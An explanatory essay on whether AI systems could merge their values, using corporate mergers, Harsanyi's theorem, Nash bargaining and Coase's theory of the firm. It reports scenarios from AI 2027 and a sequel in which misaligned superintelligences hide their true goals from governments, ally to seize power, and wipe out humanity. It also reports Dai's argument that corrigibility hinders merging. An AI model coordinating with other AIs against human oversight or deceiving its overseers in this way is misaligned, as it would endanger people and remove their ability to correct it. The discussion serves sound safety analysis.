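# Corporate merger failures as evidence on whether AI systems could merge their values

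## The proposal that AI systems could merge, and the comparison with companies

Value merging is a proposed way for AI systems with different goals to cooperate by becoming, or jointly building, a single agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. The proposal concerns future systems more capable than today's. Writers on AI safety have debated it since at least 2008, and early on they began comparing it to the merger of two companies. Companies merge often and many of their mergers disappoint, which raises the question of whether these failures are evidence that merged AI systems would fail too.

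The comparison goes back to Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a short message to SL4, a mailing list where people argued about the long-term future of AI. Dai, a computer engineer, started from two ordinary corporations that want to cooperate for mutual gain. They can trade or merge, and Dai treated the choice as depending on which option has lower overhead.

### Two corporations

If the corporations trade, they stay separate and deal by contract. They have to bargain over the terms and then make sure the other side keeps them. Some deals that would have helped both sides never happen because one side knows something the other doesn't. For example, a seller who alone knows the condition of a machine may be unable to convince a buyer that it is worth the price. Economists call these problems transaction costs.

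The alternative is a corporate merger, which brings two companies under one ownership. Sometimes they join as equals, but more often one of them, the acquirer, buys the other, the target. The usual reason to merge is a joint gain, which is the increase in the companies' combined value caused by the merger, however the owners divide it. Suppose the acquirer is worth 100 and the target 50, and together they would be worth 160, a joint gain of 10. If the acquirer pays 65 in cash for the target, the target's owners gain 15 and the acquirer's owners lose 5. Whether the acquirer's owners gained is therefore a separate question from whether the merger created value.

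Merging removes some transaction costs, since two divisions of one company don't need an enforceable contract every time they work together. In Dai's account, it also adds agency costs, which arise whenever one person acts for another and the two want different things. The term comes from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). TheoryHub, an online reference work on academic theories, lists the three components of their definition in its entry on *agency costs*. The owner (the "principal") spends money on monitoring, such as audits. The manager (the "agent") spends money on bonding, which means giving assurances of good behaviour. Some loss remains after this spending, because the manager's interests still diverge from the owner's. For example, someone who used to run their own company and now runs a division for distant shareholders may well prefer a large staff to a large profit.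 A merger contract doesn't remove that preference, so the cost continues for as long as the company employs people.

### Two AI systems

The part of Dai's argument about AI uses two terms from decision theory. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Agents seldom know for certain what their acts will lead to, so under the theory they should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

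An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, which becomes important when two agents want to add their utilities together.

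Dai's AIs are agents of this kind. For them, to merge is to create a third AI, which tries to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and to hand over to it all their information and physical assets. If the original utility functions are U₁ and U₂, the new AI maximises the expected value of

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

where the weight w, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much the first AI's wishes count. (In a note for decision theorists, Dai added that the new AI would average the two AIs' prior beliefs as well as their utilities.)

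The argument depends on a difference in agency costs. A hired manager continues to have wishes that the owners do not share, so the owners must keep monitoring the manager. The third AI, if built correctly, would have no wishes apart from the weighted average. Each of its makers could check this during construction and would have nothing to monitor afterwards. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running, a claim that needs separate examination. AIs that traded instead of merging would still face the same transaction costs as before. The balance between agency costs and transaction costs, which often keeps corporations separate, would therefore shift towards merging.

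Dai concluded that, if this analysis is correct, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily, step by step, until a single AI remains that maximises a weighted average of all the original utility functions. Dai called this last AI a singleton, a common term among AI writers for a sole decision-maker.

Some minds might be unable to merge in this way but able to rewrite themselves. Dai thought that a group of them could agree to each adopt the same combined utility function, and that this would work as well as a merger if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. The process might then stop at two blocs, one step short of a singleton, because there would be no third party left for them to trust.

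The argument assumes that an intelligent agent can be described as optimising for a goal. Dai had earlier argued against equating intelligent agents with optimisers, and suggested here only that the description might fit the goals an agent has left after dealing with those that do not take this form, such as answering philosophical questions. Dai also did not regard the weighted average as settled. Less than two months later, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) gave cases in which two AIs would refuse to merge on those terms.

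### Values handshakes and later scenarios

The same idea later became known as a "values handshake". The term goes back at least to *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story that the blogger Scott Alexander reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017, about five years after writing it. In the story, a newly built superintelligence works out that an older one almost certainly exists and could destroy it, so it negotiates terms of surrender with a simulation of the older one. The simulated elder replies that it cannot know whether it is the oldest either, so both do better if they promise to protect each other. Some superintelligences go further and adopt the average of their two value systems. Each then has to promote the other's values as well as its own, but its own values are nearly certain to survive, whereas before it faced a fifty per cent chance of annihilation.

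Alexander put the case more plainly in a later essay, *The Hour I First Believed*, which LessWrong's page on *Values handshakes* quotes at length. An AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and an AI from the Andromeda galaxy wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the Earth AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, each rewrites itself as an agreed successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. They save the resources that the war and arming for it would use up, and they avoid the risk that the winner emerges too weak to resist somebody else. Alexander also thought the merger better than a peace treaty that gives half the universe to each, because some resources may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, and a single successor can put each to its best use without trading. Dai's message left open how to set the weights,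 and Alexander's version sets them by the odds of victory.

Merging also appears in *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story. In one ending, an American and a Chinese superintelligence halt an arms race by designing a joint successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them both. The two governments believe its goal is for both nations to flourish. Its real goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs, neither of which shares human values, and in 2030 it wipes out humanity. According to an appendix, such a design is impossible today but will be easy once developers know how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend, because a method for aligning an AI with a specification would also align it with a treaty.

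The company comparison appears in a sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, a Chinese AI, Deep-1, and a stolen American one, Agent-4, enter into "something akin to a 'corporate merger'", with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout one company's operations. This is hardly a merger in Dai's sense, since both AIs keep their own goals. They stay loyal because neither can yet seize power alone. The scenario also includes an ordinary corporate merger, in which one AI company folds into a larger one. The smaller company's shareholders receive 40 per cent of the combined firm, its chief executive becomes president, and the acquirer's AI model becomes the only flagship. People use "merger" for an alliance, a purchase and a fusion of goals, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

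### Why the question matters for AI risk

If AIs can merge, they may be able to keep the peace among themselves without any institution that also protects people. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped such institutions would protect people in *Prefer Law To Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009). He compared a future full of vastly more capable robots to a foreign country where one plans to retire. Retirees have few skills to offer and need the locals to respect their property, but they need not care much what the locals value. Hanson argued that people could live long and comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves, so people should work for good law that both sides accept.

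Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argued that AIs able to combine their utility functions would have no reason to use laws among themselves, let alone the laws that protect humans, so efforts to carry present institutions into an age of AI would probably be futile. Hanson has doubted that even perfectly matched values would guarantee good coordination.

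Dai saw a second implication, for the design of safe AI. Many researchers want safety methods that leave an AI able to compete with less careful rivals. If merging is a large part of competitiveness, those methods have to preserve the ability to merge. A corrigible AI, which lets a human shut it down or change how it works, seemingly could not merge with an AI that isn't corrigible or that answers to different people, because the partner's goals would then depend on a system that someone else could shut down or change. Dai gave this as a reason for pessimism about some approaches to safety. The problem is smaller if merging turns out to be difficult or unrewarding, which is one reason to want evidence about merging.

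Soon afterwards, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai asked why firms stop growing at a certain size, even in industries where larger firms can produce more cheaply. Dai's answer was that the costs of coordinating people rise faster than their number. An AI-run company whose workers all wanted what its chief executive wanted would avoid almost all of the costs that come from differences in values, such as monitoring and the deals that fall through because colleagues hide what they know, so it could grow far larger. It would not need utility functions or a merger, since copies of one obedient AI would be enough. Dai thought it plausible that some countries would put their whole productive economy under a single AI to outcompete the rest. The post assumes that large organisations struggle because their members want different things. To the extent that they struggle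 for other reasons, AIs with identical goals might struggle as well.

### The argument from failed mergers

In Dai's message companies serve as a contrast: they pay agency costs for ever, and AIs would not have to. A sceptic can turn the comparison the other way and treat companies as a precedent. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A corporate merger is an attempt to make two agents into one.
2. Corporate mergers often fail.
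3. They fail because the two companies' cultures clash, because people inside the merged company have divergent incentives, and because integration is costly.
4. Merging AI systems would face the same causes of failure.
5. So value merging would often fail.

Culture here means the shared conventions, language and expectations that let members of a firm act together without spelling everything out. Integration costs are the one-off and transitional costs of making two organisations, or two systems, work as one. Neither appears in Dai's message. Dai had already addressed the point about incentives, since agency costs arise from divergent incentives and a single check during construction was supposed to end them. But someone could fully accept that reply and still expect merged AIs to fail because of culture or integration costs.

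The next two sections, on compromise utility functions and on why firms replace contracts with common ownership, concern premise 1. The section on failure rates covers premise 2. The sections on culture, incentives and integration examine premises 3 and 4 together, and the section on how AIs could learn each other's wishes and trust the result also covers premise 4. The last two sections consider whether the conclusion in line 5 follows.

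## What a compromise utility function is, and when both sides would accept it

The weighted average that Dai's third AI maximises is a compromise utility function, which means the utility function of a merged agent. For agents A and B, with utility functions UA and UB, it is

U = wA × UA + wB × UB

where the positive weights wA and wB add up to 1.

Suppose A and B have to divide a resource, with a share x going to A and the rest, 1 − x, to B. A's utility is √x and B's is √(1 − x), so both have diminishing returns, and each needs four times as much to be twice as well off. With equal weights, the merged agent gives half to each. With weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, it gives A 80 per cent and B 20 per cent, because at that split a little more of the resource would add the same amount to the weighted total whichever side received it.

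A side's weight in the compromise utility function is therefore not the same as its share of the resource. With the utilities above, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give A about 69 per cent of the resource. Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs, which agreed on a 60-40 mix, would have to settle whether that meant weights or shares.

Weights also depend on the units of utility, and utility has no natural unit. If we multiply all the utilities in the umbrella example by ten, the walker still makes the same choices. But in a sum with somebody else's utilities, the walker's wishes would count ten times as much. The parties therefore have to agree on their scales before a weight of one half has a definite meaning.

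### Why add utilities at all?

The standard reason comes from a theorem about ethics. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, wanted to know how a group's preferences should depend on those of its members. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the theorem three assumptions:

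1. The group ranks uncertain prospects as an expected-utility maximiser would.
2. So does each member.
3. If every member finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the group. If in addition some member finds it better, the group finds it better too.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with positive weights. Harsanyi's original version had a weaker third assumption, that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Under that assumption, the group's utility is still a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant (Mongin 1994), but the weights need not be positive. The group could therefore prefer whatever its members disliked.

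*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the theorem using an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a scale that runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. An apple is worth *a* on Ann's scale, and a strawberry is worth *s* on Bob's. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas.

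Suppose Ann and Bob could face either of two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither of them cares which toss takes place, so the group can't care either. Since the group maximises expected utility, its utility for "apple and strawberry" must equal its utility for Ann's apple alone plus its utility for Bob's strawberry alone, which is why the utilities are added.

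As long as Bob has a coconut whatever happens, the group has to rank prospects exactly as Ann does. So if the group gives the outcome "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob" a utility of w, an apple for Ann must be worth a × w to the group. Likewise, a strawberry for Bob is worth s × v, where v is the group's utility for "banana for Bob, coconut for Ann". The total is a × w + s × v, with w and v as the weights.

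None of the three assumptions determines how large w is compared with v. A group can set w at 0.9 to favour Ann or at 0.1 to favour Bob. Greaves accepts the objection that Harsanyi established only a weighted sum. Each utility function comes from one person's ranking of risky prospects, and two separate rankings provide no way to compare a unit of Ann's utility with a unit of Bob's.

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for many people. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.) This AI also maximises a weighted sum of those people's utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. That is a gap in the argument for utilitarianism in ethics, and it means that two AIs planning to merge would have to bargain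 over the weights.

### How bargaining settles the weights

Two parties who bargain sensibly won't settle on a deal if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. They will choose a deal on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of deals where neither side can gain unless the other loses.

The frontier leads to weighted sums by a different route from Harsanyi's. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017) imagined two players who build a machine to act for them both. Each policy the machine could follow is a point on a graph, with the first player's expected utility on one axis and the second's on the other. If the machine can choose between policies at random, the points fill a region with no dents, because a lottery between two policies lies on the straight line between them. Every efficient policy lies on the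 region's outer edge, where one can draw a straight line that touches the policy's point without cutting into the region. The line's slope gives a pair of weights, and the policy maximises the sum of the two players' expected utilities under those weights.

Efficiency alone isn't enough for both players to accept a machine, though. As Critch points out, a machine that serves only the first player is also efficient.

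Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick a single deal. He assumed two rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and set both utilities to zero at the point where they fail to agree. A fair bargain then has to meet three conditions. No available deal is better for both people. If the situation is symmetrical, both get the same utility. And if they would choose a deal from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it. The only rule that satisfies all three is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains. The two utilities don't need a common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same deal still has the largest product.

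In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small objects. Under the rule, Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack. In return he gets a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The weights we can work out from this deal are 5/17 for Bill's utility and 12/17 for Jack's, and a merged agent using them would put every object where the bargain puts it. Jack's weight is larger because the numbers on his scale happen to be smaller, not because he came out ahead.

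A side's power affects the compromise by changing what it can expect without a deal. Suppose A and B have the same square-root utilities as before and would fight if they failed to agree. A would win 60 per cent of the time, and the winner would get the whole resource undamaged. Fighting is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Nash's rule gives A about 61 per cent of the resource, which corresponds to weights of roughly 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. Both prefer this to fighting, even though the war would destroy nothing, because with diminishing returns their guaranteed shares are worth more to them than a gamble on the whole resource.

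Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced some of Nash's conditions and arrived at a different unique solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Nash's own solution still follows if one replaces the demand for efficiency with a requirement that both sides gain by agreeing. But two AIs could understand all of this perfectly and still prefer different rules, each favouring the one that gives it more.

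Companies have an easier time because they bargain in money. Nash showed that when every extra dollar is worth the same to both sides, they should choose the arrangement that creates the most total value and split the gain equally with a payment. In the earlier merger example, with a joint gain of 10, the acquirer would pay 55 for a target worth 50, and both sets of owners would gain 5. Because the price divides the gain, the merged company can simply pursue profit. Two AIs that want different things may have no such currency. In that case, they would have to write the division of the gains into the merged agent's goals.

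### The cake problem

The square-root example came out well because both agents had diminishing returns. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gives an example without them. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and the hundredth cake is worth as much to them as the first. If the merged agent gives one person's utility even slightly more weight, that person gets all the cake. If the weights are exactly equal, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the cake, and the tiniest incentive could sway it.

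Under Nash's rule, the two sides would share the cake equally. But the frontier here is a straight line, so a merged agent with equal weights is indifferent between the equal split and every other division, and it might not choose the equal split. Critch suggested changing the two utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves, which would leave both sides only very slightly worse off.

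A commenter on Ngo's argument thought the example understated how willing such agents would be to gamble. Suppose the merged agent can make 12 cakes for whichever of Alice and Bob is easier to supply, or 10 for the other, and nobody knows in advance who will be easier. If it spends half its budget on each, Alice gets 6 or 5 cakes, an average of 5.5. If it spends the whole budget on whoever is easier to supply, she gets 12 cakes or none, an average of 6. The same is true for Bob, so if each of them values each extra cake as much as the last, both would take the gamble and want a merged agent that doesn't care who gets the cake.

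Ngo agreed, but thought the arrangement would fail as soon as the bargaining was less than ideal. Each side gains by misrepresenting what its cakes cost. A side that learns it will get no more cake has a strong motive to break the deal. Outsiders can also interfere. An ally of Alice's could offer the merged agent cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would use Bob's resources to benefit Alice. I see these as problems of enforcement and information more than faults in the formula, but a merger still has to solve them.

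### Two mergers that rational AIs would refuse

The cases of refused mergers that Dai described in September 2008 show a related difficulty. In the first, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, since satisfying both would take 120 per cent of the universe. They have a reason to cooperate because both could fail, for example if they fight a ruinous war or split the universe in half.

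Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI build a third AI that weights their goals equally, with a utility of 1 for reaching each target. It can pursue only one of them, so it picks whichever is more likely to succeed. If the chances are 81 per cent for paperclips and 80 per cent for staples, it makes paperclips and the staple AI gets nothing. The staple AI can work this out beforehand, so it refuses to merge.

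Something like a coin toss would satisfy both AIs, because it leaves each with a chance of success close to one half. But no expected-utility maximiser can prefer the toss to both of the options it chooses between, because the toss's expected utility is an average of theirs and can't be higher than the larger of the two. If the weights were adjusted until the merged AI was exactly indifferent, it would be willing to toss a coin but would have no reason to, and any new information about paperclips or staples would break the tie. The two AIs can therefore both accept a merger only if the merged agent breaks the rules of rationality that they follow.

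In Dai's other example, the AIs want similar things but disagree about the facts. They find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try combinations the next day for one dollar per try. Both AIs value the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure of its guess at the combination, but their guesses differ because they started from different prior beliefs.

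If the AIs stay separate, each expects to get 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own guess, which is more than 2, so both try. If they merge and average their beliefs, the merged AI gives each guess a probability of only 0.45. Trying a guess is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the merged AI leaves the safe alone. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

The merged AI may well be more sensible than the original AIs. Two different guesses can't both be right, so at least one of the originals is badly overconfident. Greaves mentions that some economists object to Harsanyi's third assumption on similar grounds, arguing that people's factual beliefs deserve less deference than their tastes. That may be a good reason for a government to overrule its citizens' bets, but it doesn't help get a voluntary merger signed, since each AI decides whether to sign by its own beliefs.

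Dai concluded that decision theory developed to describe and guide individuals, and that AIs that represent a group's interests and beliefs may need a broader notion of rationality. The two main attempts to fix the weighted sum each address a different example.

### Drawing lots for the weights

The AIs in the paperclip case can fix the problem by letting chance decide. They bargain over a probability distribution of weights, draw one pair of weights from it, and build an agent that maximises the resulting weighted sum. For example, they could toss a fair coin and build a paperclip maximiser on heads and a staple maximiser on tails. Either agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and both AIs had a fair chance beforehand. Nash allowed for this in 1950, when he noted that a fair bargain might be an agreement to decide by chance who gains. The same method lets Alice and Bob share their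 risk equally when the frontier is flat.

One theoretical drawback is that a group that insists on tossing the coin, when it could simply choose one of the outcomes, violates the axiom of independence, a basic principle of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the economist Peter Diamond, who made an objection of this kind to Harsanyi in 1967. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematics of agency, also rejects the axiom, because he thinks rational agents should be able to stick to a fair arrangement they have agreed on.

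The practical drawback is that whichever side loses the coin toss gains nothing by keeping the agreement and has every reason to break it. How serious this is depends on timing. Critch's machine generates its own random numbers, at or before its first action, and uses them to choose permanently which policy to follow. If both AIs have handed over all their assets by then, the loser has no means of breaking the agreement. If they toss the coin first, the loser may refuse to hand over its assets.

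### Betting future influence

The fix in the safe example is to stop averaging beliefs. Critch showed that an efficient machine has to judge each player's expected utility by that player's own beliefs, and that the weights must shift over time towards whichever player better predicts what the machine observes. At every step, a player's weight is proportional to their original weight multiplied by the probability that player assigned to the observations so far.

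In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will find a cake and divide it. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10 per cent chance that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse. If the robot always splits the cake in half, both get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when the cake looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

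No robot with fixed weights can match this. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever colour it sees. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it always splits the cake, and above 2/3 it always gives Alice the whole cake. At the borderline weights the robot is indifferent and could let the colour break the tie, but Critch found that one of the players still does worse than 27. A robot can match the result if its weights change with the colour it sees. Both weights start at one half. If the cake looks red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and Bob's falls to 0.1, so Alice gets the cake.

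With the safe, a merged AI could similarly try both guesses and then use the contents for the goals of whichever AI had guessed correctly. Each AI would again expect 2.7 by its own beliefs, so it would have no reason to refuse. Dai's original proposal, which averaged the two AIs' prior beliefs along with their utilities, rules out this arrangement.

The result also partly answers Dai's worry about rationality. Critch's machine behaves exactly like a single expected-utility maximiser with the unusual belief that either the world works as Alice thinks and her wishes are the ones to satisfy, or it works as Bob thinks and his are. The machine updates this belief on evidence as it would any other. When the players have the same beliefs, the weights stay constant, giving Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum as a special case.

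The bets can shift nearly all the weight to one side. If the robot sees three more red cakes after the merger, each nine times as likely on Alice's beliefs as on Bob's, their weights go from equal to 729 to 1 in Alice's favor. Bob agreed to this because he expected to win. Both sides can therefore be eager to accept a merger that will almost certainly leave one of them with next to nothing, and the loser of a bet has the same motive to renege as the loser of a coin toss.

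Critch acknowledged that the result assumes each player knows exactly what the other believes and still disagrees. In practice, Alice might treat Bob's confidence as evidence, especially if he has seen things she hasn't, and she might give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows. He also acknowledged that the result doesn't guarantee that each player does better than they would without a deal, or that anyone has an incentive to report their beliefs and wishes honestly.

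### Coalitions with separate decision rights

In all these designs, the original agents disappear and only their weights remain. Ngo (2025) considered this the basic mistake. Once Alice and Bob have become a single maximiser, nothing in it separately protects Alice's interests or Bob's. They can't add a concern for fairness between them afterwards, so they have to get the weights right for every situation that might come up, and real agents can't foresee them all.

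Ngo proposes an alternative he calls coalitional agency, in which the merged agent is a coalition whose members keep some control over its decisions. They bargain over a decision-making procedure rather than over outcomes or weights, and the procedure can also handle problems nobody has foreseen. He wants it to be incentive-compatible, meaning each member does best by reporting its wishes truthfully and following the rules. A familiar example is "I cut, you choose", where one person divides the cake and the other picks a piece. The members could also take charge of different kinds of decision, vote, draw lots to decide whose turn it is, or let one member choose which other member to delegate to.

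Ngo acknowledges that such procedures are hard to design and that their behaviour is hard to predict. An expected-utility maximiser does whatever best serves its goals according to its beliefs, but a coalition may have no beliefs or goals beyond those of its members. The work is also unfinished. On *Richard Ngo*, his mentor page for the MATS research programme, he still lists agents that merge with and threaten each other among the things that existing theories handle poorly.

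One commenter replied with the frontier argument that two merging AIs will want a point on the Pareto frontier, since otherwise another merger would be better for at least one of them and no worse for the other. The mergers that reach the frontier are exactly those that produce a maximiser of some weighted sum of their utility functions, with a coin toss to choose the weights where the frontier is flat. Realistic agents care about many things besides cake, so the commenter expected their frontiers to curve and the coin toss to be unnecessary.

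Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions, they will sometimes act at cross purposes. It would be more efficient for one of them to decide everything while taking full account of the other's wishes. But nobody sensible would agree to that, because a spouse with all the power has little reason to keep considering the other. So both prefer to keep some power and accept the inefficiency. Ngo thought countries accept the waste of democratic competition for the same reason.

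Another commenter pointed to a remedy that spouses don't have: the joint construction in Dai's original proposal, where both AIs watch as their replacement is built and can check what it will want. Ngo thought this would work only for AIs whose code contains an explicit utility function. If the AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, there is nothing to read off and average. (He remarked that companies come fairly close to having an explicit goal, and that this helps them to merge.)

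The two sides hardly disagree about the mathematics. The frontier argument is correct if the AIs can build any merged agent they like and trust it. Ngo asks what they should do if they can only make arrangements that consult the existing agents, in which case the efficient point may be out of reach. He accepts that the two models converge for agents that plan almost perfectly, but expects coalitions to be the better model well past the point where AIs surpass humans. Another critic instead expected tightly cooperating parts to become components of a single maximiser, as the specialised organisms in a Portuguese man o' war act as one animal, though neither side has much evidence yet.

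### Adding preferences and averaging behaviour

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) presents formal results that bear on when every member of a merged agent can benefit. It models an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, much as a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The agent assigns higher probabilities to outcomes it favours more, and its utility for each outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability.

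Two common ways to combine such agents are linear and logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of their probabilities, which amounts to drawing lots for which agent gets to act. Logarithmic pooling raises each agent's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since utilities here are logarithms of probabilities, this is the same as taking a weighted sum of the utilities and converting it back into probabilities. Logarithmic pooling is the closest counterpart in this model to Harsanyi's sum.

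Lee and colleagues compared what each member expects from the pool with what it would expect under its own probabilities. They proved that linear pooling can never make some members better off without making others worse off. The same is true of logarithmic pooling when there are only two possible outcomes, because raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every member strictly better off.

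Suppose A and B each give 95 per cent to a compromise, 4 per cent to their own favourite alternative and 1 per cent to the other's, and they pool with equal weights.

| | Compromise | A's alternative | B's alternative | A's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95% | 4% | 1% | −0.224 |
| Linear pool | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% | −0.244 |
| Logarithmic pool | 96% | 2% | 2% | −0.207 |

B's results mirror A's. Logarithmic pooling helps because it gives little probability to outcomes that either side considers very unlikely, which leaves more for the compromise that both favour. But these two agents already agreed almost completely. If each gave 48 per cent to the compromise, 48 per cent to its own alternative and 4 per cent to the other's, the logarithmic pool would lower each agent's expected utility from −0.83 to −1.19.

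But that standard is demanding, because it compares the merger with each agent getting its own way entirely, which two rivals in the same world can't both do. Nash's bargainers and Dai's AIs instead compare a merger with what would happen if they failed to agree, which may be a war. Agents that fail the test in this model could still have good reason to merge.

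## When firms replace contracts with common ownership

Two companies merge by putting their assets under one owner, not by agreeing on a compromise utility function. The owner's managers can then give orders where the companies used to sign contracts. Economists have asked since the 1930s when this is worthwhile. Their answers bear on the sceptic's first premise, that a corporate merger is an attempt to make two agents into one.

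### Coase's question

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that the economics of the time did not explain why people set up organisations in which managers coordinate work that prices could coordinate. Textbooks described an economy coordinated by prices, in which workers move to where their labour earns more until the difference disappears. Inside a company, a worker moves from department Y to department X because somebody tells them to.

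The Russian Revolution had sharpened the puzzle. Coase (1991) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, that Lenin had said Russia's economy would be run as one big factory. Many Western economists thought this was impossible, yet the West had factories too, and some were extremely large.

Coase's answer was that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long-term contract avoids repeated bargaining, but the further ahead it reaches, the less the buyer can specify what they will need. So the two sides agree only on limits, and the buyer fills in the details later. In employment, for example, a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits in return for a wage, and that one agreement replaces a series of contracts. The costs it saves are the transaction costs in Dai's message.

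But if organising saves money, why doesn't one big firm produce everything? Coase gave three reasons why costs inside a firm may rise as it grows:

1. Each extra transaction may cost more to organise than the last.
2. The people in charge may make more mistakes about where to use their resources.
3. Some inputs may become more expensive. For example, a good manager may want extra pay to run a department of a large company instead of a small business of their own.

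He expected the first two problems to get worse as a firm's activities spread over more places, became less alike, or faced prices that changed more often.

A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. Suppose each activity brought in-house saves 5 in market costs, and organising the first costs 2, the second 3, the third 4, and so on. The firm gains from the first three, breaks even on the fourth and should leave the fifth to the market. On this view, whether merging beats trading depends on how much the firm already does.

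Coase also distinguished two kinds of merger. In a "combination", one management takes over transactions that two managements used to organise. It becomes an "integration" if the two firms used to trade with each other, as when a carmaker buys its parts supplier. Later theories are mostly about integration. Rival AIs that merge to avoid a war look more like competing firms that combine, so these theories fit them less closely.

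The "Coase theorem" is a separate result, named by the economist George Stigler and based on Coase's later article *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). According to the theorem, if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on whatever arrangement creates the most wealth, no matter who holds which rights at the start. Suppose a factory's smoke does 50 of damage to a laundry, and a filter costs 30. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry pays for the filter, because it costs less than the damage. Coase regarded the theorem as a step towards studying a world where transactions do cost something. In his 1937 article, he had explained firms by those transaction costs, which the theorem assumes are zero.

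### Investments that tie two firms together

Coase had said little about which transactions would be expensive on the market, so anyone could explain any arrangement after the fact by pointing to some transaction cost. Williamson (2009) conceded in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that this had given the idea a bad name. He proposed looking at asset specificity, which is how much value an investment loses if its owner has to move it to another use or customer. A buyer may have dozens of possible suppliers at the start, but once one of them has built equipment that suits only this buyer, the two depend on each other.

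Crémer (2010), in *Solving the "Selective Intervention" Puzzle*, uses an example from Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) to illustrate when common ownership makes more sense than a contract. One oil well in the desert sends its oil to a refinery through a pipeline, while another on the coast sends its oil by boat. If the coastal well's owner falls out with the shipper, the owner can hire another boat and the shipper can serve other wells. The desert well, the pipeline and the refinery are useless without one another. Crémer reports that 90 per cent of his graduate students see straight away that common ownership makes more sense in the desert.

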